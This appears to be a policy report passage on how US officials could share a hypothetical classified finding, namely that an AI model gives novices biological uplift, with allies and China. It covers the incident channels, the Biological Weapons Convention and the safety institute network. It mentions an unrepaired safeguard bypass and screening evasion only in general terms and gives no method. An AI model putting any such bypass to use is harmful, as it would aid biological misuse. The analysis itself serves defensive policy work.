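The lab will first use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* does not list testing new models for dangerous capabilities among these first tasks, so the lab would complement UK AISI. If UK AISI learned that the hypothetical model made a certain kind of attack easier, the lab could help work out how to detect or treat the resulting disease.

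American officials could not assume the lab's scientists were eligible to read the Secret addendum. The lab will be an independent non-profit, so British officials would need to find out whether the UK's security agreement covers its staff and premises. They could arrange clearances for a few of its biologists while recruitment continues.

The lab will also depend on OpenAI and Anthropic, which the White House reportedly asked to withhold models from UK AISI. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, along with model access and technical support. Together these commitments could be worth twice the government's funding for the lab. An export-control order like the one in June could suddenly prevent British scientists from using the credits.

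The partnership with Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, is less exposed to US government decisions. Basecamp's models could keep some of the lab's work going during a dispute, but UK AISI would still need access to any new American chatbot to evaluate it.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he was opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries. The announcement, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, also committed the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Countries with small institutes could gain a second source of advice if CAISI stayed silent. UK AISI could teach Kenyan testers its own methods and tell them what it had found in a public model. It would still need the developer's agreement before discussing an unreleased model.

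## What can be said to China

The United States has no known agreement with China to protect classified information, so none of the arrangements through which an ally might receive the hypothetical finding include China. American officials may still want to tell China something, because a Chinese developer could soon build a model with the same dangerous ability, and an outbreak that began in either country could reach the other.

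### The legal position

CAISI could share unclassified information with Chinese officials if its superiors agreed and neither export controls nor a promise to the developer prevented it. Before releasing the Secret addendum, US officials would normally have to conclude that China would protect it and would not use it against American interests, and few would formally endorse that conclusion.

Only senior officials could authorise an exception. An agency head could do so for intelligence, the Secretary of Defense for military information, and the president for either. A decision about China would probably go to the White House anyway, because it would affect foreign policy as well as security.

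The closest precedents are warnings about terrorism. Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, generally requires US intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, of threats to kill or seriously injure them. In early 2024 the United States warned Iran before a bombing in Kerman and Russia before an attack on a Moscow concert hall. If the threat assessment showed that a group planned to use the model against people in a Chinese city, officials could warn Beijing in the same way without revealing their source. The duty would probably not apply to a test result with no known attacker or victim.

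A warning to a rival may also be disbelieved. Three days before the Moscow attack, President Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail.

Officials can classify the existence of a finding as well as its contents. If a Chinese diplomat then asked whether US testers had found a biological danger in an AI model, an American official could neither confirm nor deny it. The official would have to give the same answer about safe models, because refusing to answer only about dangerous ones would identify them. US officials could avoid this problem by leaving the existence of the finding and the overall risk level unclassified.

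US export controls can restrict even unclassified material. They cover some technology for producing dangerous biological agents, so a developer might need a licence to send detailed test questions to a Chinese laboratory. They generally do not cover published information, such as a public guide to running uplift studies.

### Government talks since 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI risks in California in November 2023, and delegations from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal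 to limit a technology as "a trap". The short official accounts of the meeting did not mention biology.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals, mainly because of its hacking ability.

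The two governments held what China calls their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that follow-up work would stay within the trade consultations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

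In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would alert each other quickly to serious incidents involving AI models (etnet, *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解*, 2026). He also hoped they would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*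 reports that no written statement after the meeting included this agreement.

The next formal dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Neither government is known to have announced that it took place or what it produced.

Public accounts of these government talks have not mentioned biology. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a Straits Times explainer published before the Shenzhen meeting, lists AI-assisted bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, but that is a journalist's list, not an agreed agenda. Biology could fit into the agenda described in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The first item on that agenda was a common way to classify and grade AI risks, including a definition of "major risk". The others were rules for reporting incidents and wider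 international participation.

The incident channel, as experts imagine it, would not suit the hypothetical finding. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. The hypothetical model has not harmed anyone or broken into anything. Officials could extend the definition of an incident to cover severe dangers discovered before release, or use the dialogue on testing instead.

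They would also need someone to call. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. Bessent's Treasury negotiators could carry a message from CAISI, but a dispute over tariffs or chips might delay it. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

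### The weapons treaty and expert channels

China and the United States both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectorate. Members can consult one another about suspected problems and have agreed to exchange annual reports on subjects including their biodefence programmes.

AI has come up at the convention's meetings as part of wider discussions of new science. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. That is a separate issue from the risk that a chatbot could help someone break the ban. The convention's meetings would be a poor place to deliver an urgent warning because they involve many governments and decide by consensus. They would suit a general statement that governments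 should test AI models for biological risk.

The International AI Safety Report is an assessment of the science by independent experts. Experts from 30 countries, including China and the United States, and from the EU and the UN worked on its interim edition, published in May 2024. The report covers biological misuse, but it relies mainly on public evidence and could not cite the Secret addendum. If CAISI published the overall uplift result, Chinese experts could help assess it in the report, though probably not within six weeks.

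Scientists have been more direct in unofficial talks. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including one against substantially helping someone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Participants in such talks can discuss ideas that officials are not ready to endorse, but they cannot promise anything for their governments. American participants with security clearances must still protect classified information.

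### China's position on AI and biology

China has accepted in official documents that AI could increase biological risks. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments expressed particular concern about advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States also signed it, so an American diplomat could start from wording that China has already approved.

A Chinese standards committee went further in the *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024, warning that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make, obtain or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0, issued a year later under the direction of China's internet regulator, gave more attention to how extremists and terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge from AI systems. It proposed controls on training data and on what models can produce.

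These documents give guidance on managing AI risks but do not commit China to publish biological test results or warn other governments about a dangerous model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has reported some test results. In 2025 it said that it could not rule out moderate biological and chemical risk for most of the models it tested, and that a firmer judgement would require more detailed work.

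China and the United States prefer different institutions. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for all countries to have equal rights in AI governance and opposes technological barriers. China has also long supported a legally binding system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and has criticised the United States for blocking one. Chinese negotiators may therefore answer a request to discuss a dangerous American model by asking about chip controls or inspections of American laboratories.

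### What the two governments could discuss

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined cooperation on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They asked whether cooperation in each area could advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or allow sabotage. They judged cooperation easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

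Bucknall and colleagues include biological evaluations among their examples of work that can involve sensitive national security information. Elicitation methods raise a separate problem because they can make a model more useful as well as improve a test. Their example is telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and later became part of how developers set up some models. A test for a dangerous ability could also help someone build a model with that ability, since they could use the score to measure progress.

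Their argument rests on the technical features of each area, not on a record of successful US-China projects. They do not rule out working together on evaluations. Rivals could study together how to make tests more reliable, using subjects such as false or biased answers, and each could then apply the lessons to biology on its own.

The table applies this reasoning to subjects that the two governments might raise.

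| Subject | What US officials could share | What they should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | The kind of result that would justify delaying a model | Detailed scores for an unreleased model |
| Testing practice | How to recruit volunteers, choose a comparison group and check a grader | Dangerous questions, prompts and scoring rubrics |
| Safeguard practice | The need to monitor misuse and retest a model after changes | Details of filters and any bypass that still works |
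| DNA synthesis screening | General rules for checking orders and customers | Ways to get a dangerous order past the checks |
| Notice of an incident | What happened, when, and whether the danger continues | Intelligence sources and unrepaired weaknesses |

Risk thresholds would be a good first topic because neither side would have to reveal what its models can do. For example, both governments could agree that a developer should delay a model if novices using it do far better on a dangerous biological task than novices using the internet. Each would still have to trust the other to run the test honestly. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri likewise proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

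DNA synthesis screening is useful even if the two governments disagree about AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check their orders and customers. Since these companies sell across borders, weak checks in one country can undermine stronger ones elsewhere. Microsoft scientists and their partners found that AI protein design tools could help dangerous orders escape detection. They worked privately with screening providers on a fix before publishing in *Science* in October 2025, and restricted access to the most sensitive data. US and Chinese officials could agree to follow a similar sequence when someone finds a way around a safeguard.

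The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. General advice on screening or on monitoring accounts could also be shared without revealing sensitive information, but the full design of a model's biological filter could not, because it could show an attacker what the filter misses.

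Verification could help later. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with approved sensors whose resolution was fixed in advance, so each knew roughly what the other could see. An AI equivalent might let China confirm that an American laboratory had run an agreed test on a particular model without seeing the questions. The secure enclaves described earlier are a step toward this, but the pilot relied on American companies to vouch for the equipment, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a rival that helped build such a system could hide a weakness in it.

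In the hypothetical case, CAISI could send Beijing a short first message saying that a new American model had helped untrained volunteers complete a dangerous biological task, and that Chinese laboratories should run their own volunteer studies on models of similar ability. Chinese officials, unlike Kenya's, would not need the model's name or release date to act on this advice. Leaving out the name would also avoid directing Chinese intelligence to a model with an unrepaired bypass, though they might still guess the model.

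### Does secrecy make China more suspicious?

Critics of classification can argue that secret work on AI and pathogens looks like weapons research from outside. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members hold dangerous agents for protective or other peaceful reasons, so compliance depends heavily on purpose. Testers would want the results of an uplift study to prevent an attack, but someone designing a training aid for attackers would want them too. A foreign government that sees only a closed laboratory has to guess which purpose the work serves.

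Classification also keeps Beijing from seeing the evidence that might persuade it to act. The Chinese delegation in Geneva treated American fears as theoretical, and a one-line warning from CAISI would do little to change that. By contrast, officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had alarmed both governments. The model's existence and hacking ability were public, so Beijing did not have to rely on a secret briefing. The example concerns cyber attacks, but it suggests that Chinese officials take a danger more seriously when their own experts can examine it.

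The dispute over American biodefence in 2001 is a useful test of this argument. On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* disclosed several secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ production plant from off-the-shelf equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and tested it with harmless organisms. Defence officials also planned to reproduce a modified pathogen that Russian scientists had described and test an American vaccine against it.

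The Bush administration said the projects were defensive and complied with the treaty. However, officials in the previous administration with access to the facts had disagreed about whether the bomb project was legal, so foreign governments had good reason to ask questions. The United States had also left the projects out of its annual reports to other members.

In July 2001, six weeks before the disclosures, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the convention. Officials told the *New York Times* that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason. The administration also argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and could expose companies' trade secrets. That December, a conference to review the convention broke up after the United States proposed ending negotiations on the agreement. The convention still has no inspection system, and Chinese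 officials still criticise Washington for it.

The 2001 case therefore supports the claim that secrecy can create suspicion and make cooperation harder. It does not show that secrecy alone caused the talks to fail, since the United States had several objections and rejected the draft before the disclosures. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because asking a chatbot questions involves no bomb or germ plant. The two cases are much closer if testers make dangerous material to check whether the model's answers work.

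US officials could have declared the biodefence projects in general terms without publishing the technical results. They could do the same for AI by announcing that a classified biological testing programme exists and saying who oversees it and which activities it forbids. Since Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI testing, the United States has had no public policy on how it would reassure other countries that such tests are defensive.

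A serious argument for secrecy is that the evidence most likely to persuade Beijing, such as the detailed uplift results and the elicitation method, could also help a weapons programme. In recent reports on arms control compliance, the State Department has said it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the biological weapons programme that Washington believes it once had. China denies ever having had one. The convention also forbids members to help any state acquire biological weapons, so an official who revealed too much could undermine the treaty that the warning was meant to support.

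Classification gives officials time to choose what to disclose, which matters because they cannot take back a published test set. They can release a risk level this month and more detail after the developer fixes the bypass. They can also tell China about a danger privately, so that terrorist groups do not learn of it from the news.

Some types of findings are more dangerous to share with China than others. A government with trained biologists would gain little from learning that a model helps novices, although that result might be its best reason to regulate its own developers. It could gain much more from a test designed for experts. US officials could therefore tell China the overall novice result and withhold the rest.

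The right to choose what to tell China is less valuable if officials never use it, or if Beijing thinks they choose only evidence that suits Washington. The best way around this is to help China produce its own evidence. The draft guide to measuring uplift that the renamed CAISI published in November 2026 is open to Chinese scientists. If a Chinese laboratory ran a similar study on a Chinese model and found the same danger, Chinese officials would not have to trust an American result.

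### China and the Network

China is outside the Network and did not sign the Seoul statement that led to it. Before the Network's first meeting, Adan and colleagues argued for wider membership. They wrote that AI-enabled biological and cyber threats can cross any border, and that the Network would have trouble establishing common safety practices without a country whose developers are close to the most advanced. They also pointed to China's apparent willingness to take part in international AI governance.

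They expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to work with a rival government. Members might share less about how they elicit dangerous abilities if Chinese officials were present. AI companies might also refuse to give an institute early access to a model if they thought the results could reach Chinese competitors. US policy makes Chinese membership even less likely, since countering authoritarian influence is one of CAISI's stated aims in the Network.

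Membership would not give China access to classified findings, because the Network has no channel for sharing them. But it would make the unclassified warning less useful. An official writing for nine other members might describe the weakness of simple tests in useful detail, but leave that detail out if China would also receive the warning. This would hurt Kenya more than the UK, because Kenya depends on the unclassified version.

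As a compromise, Adan and colleagues suggest admitting selected Chinese scientists, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers, instead of the government as a full member. They could join working groups set up for one project and a fixed period. In 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, so the Network would have an obvious body to approach.

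Even a Chinese observer would raise security questions, because a university scientist in China may have to share what they learn with the state. The Network should therefore start with material it is ready to publish. Testing how well AI safeguards work in Chinese would be a good subject, since Chinese evaluators could find mistakes that others miss and the tests could use harmless questions. If this went well, members could add ordinary laboratory biology.

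Leaving China out also carries a risk. In July 2025 Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. If that organization and the international network developed different tests, a Chinese laboratory could call a model safe while CAISI called it dangerous, and neither might know enough about the other's method to explain the disagreement.
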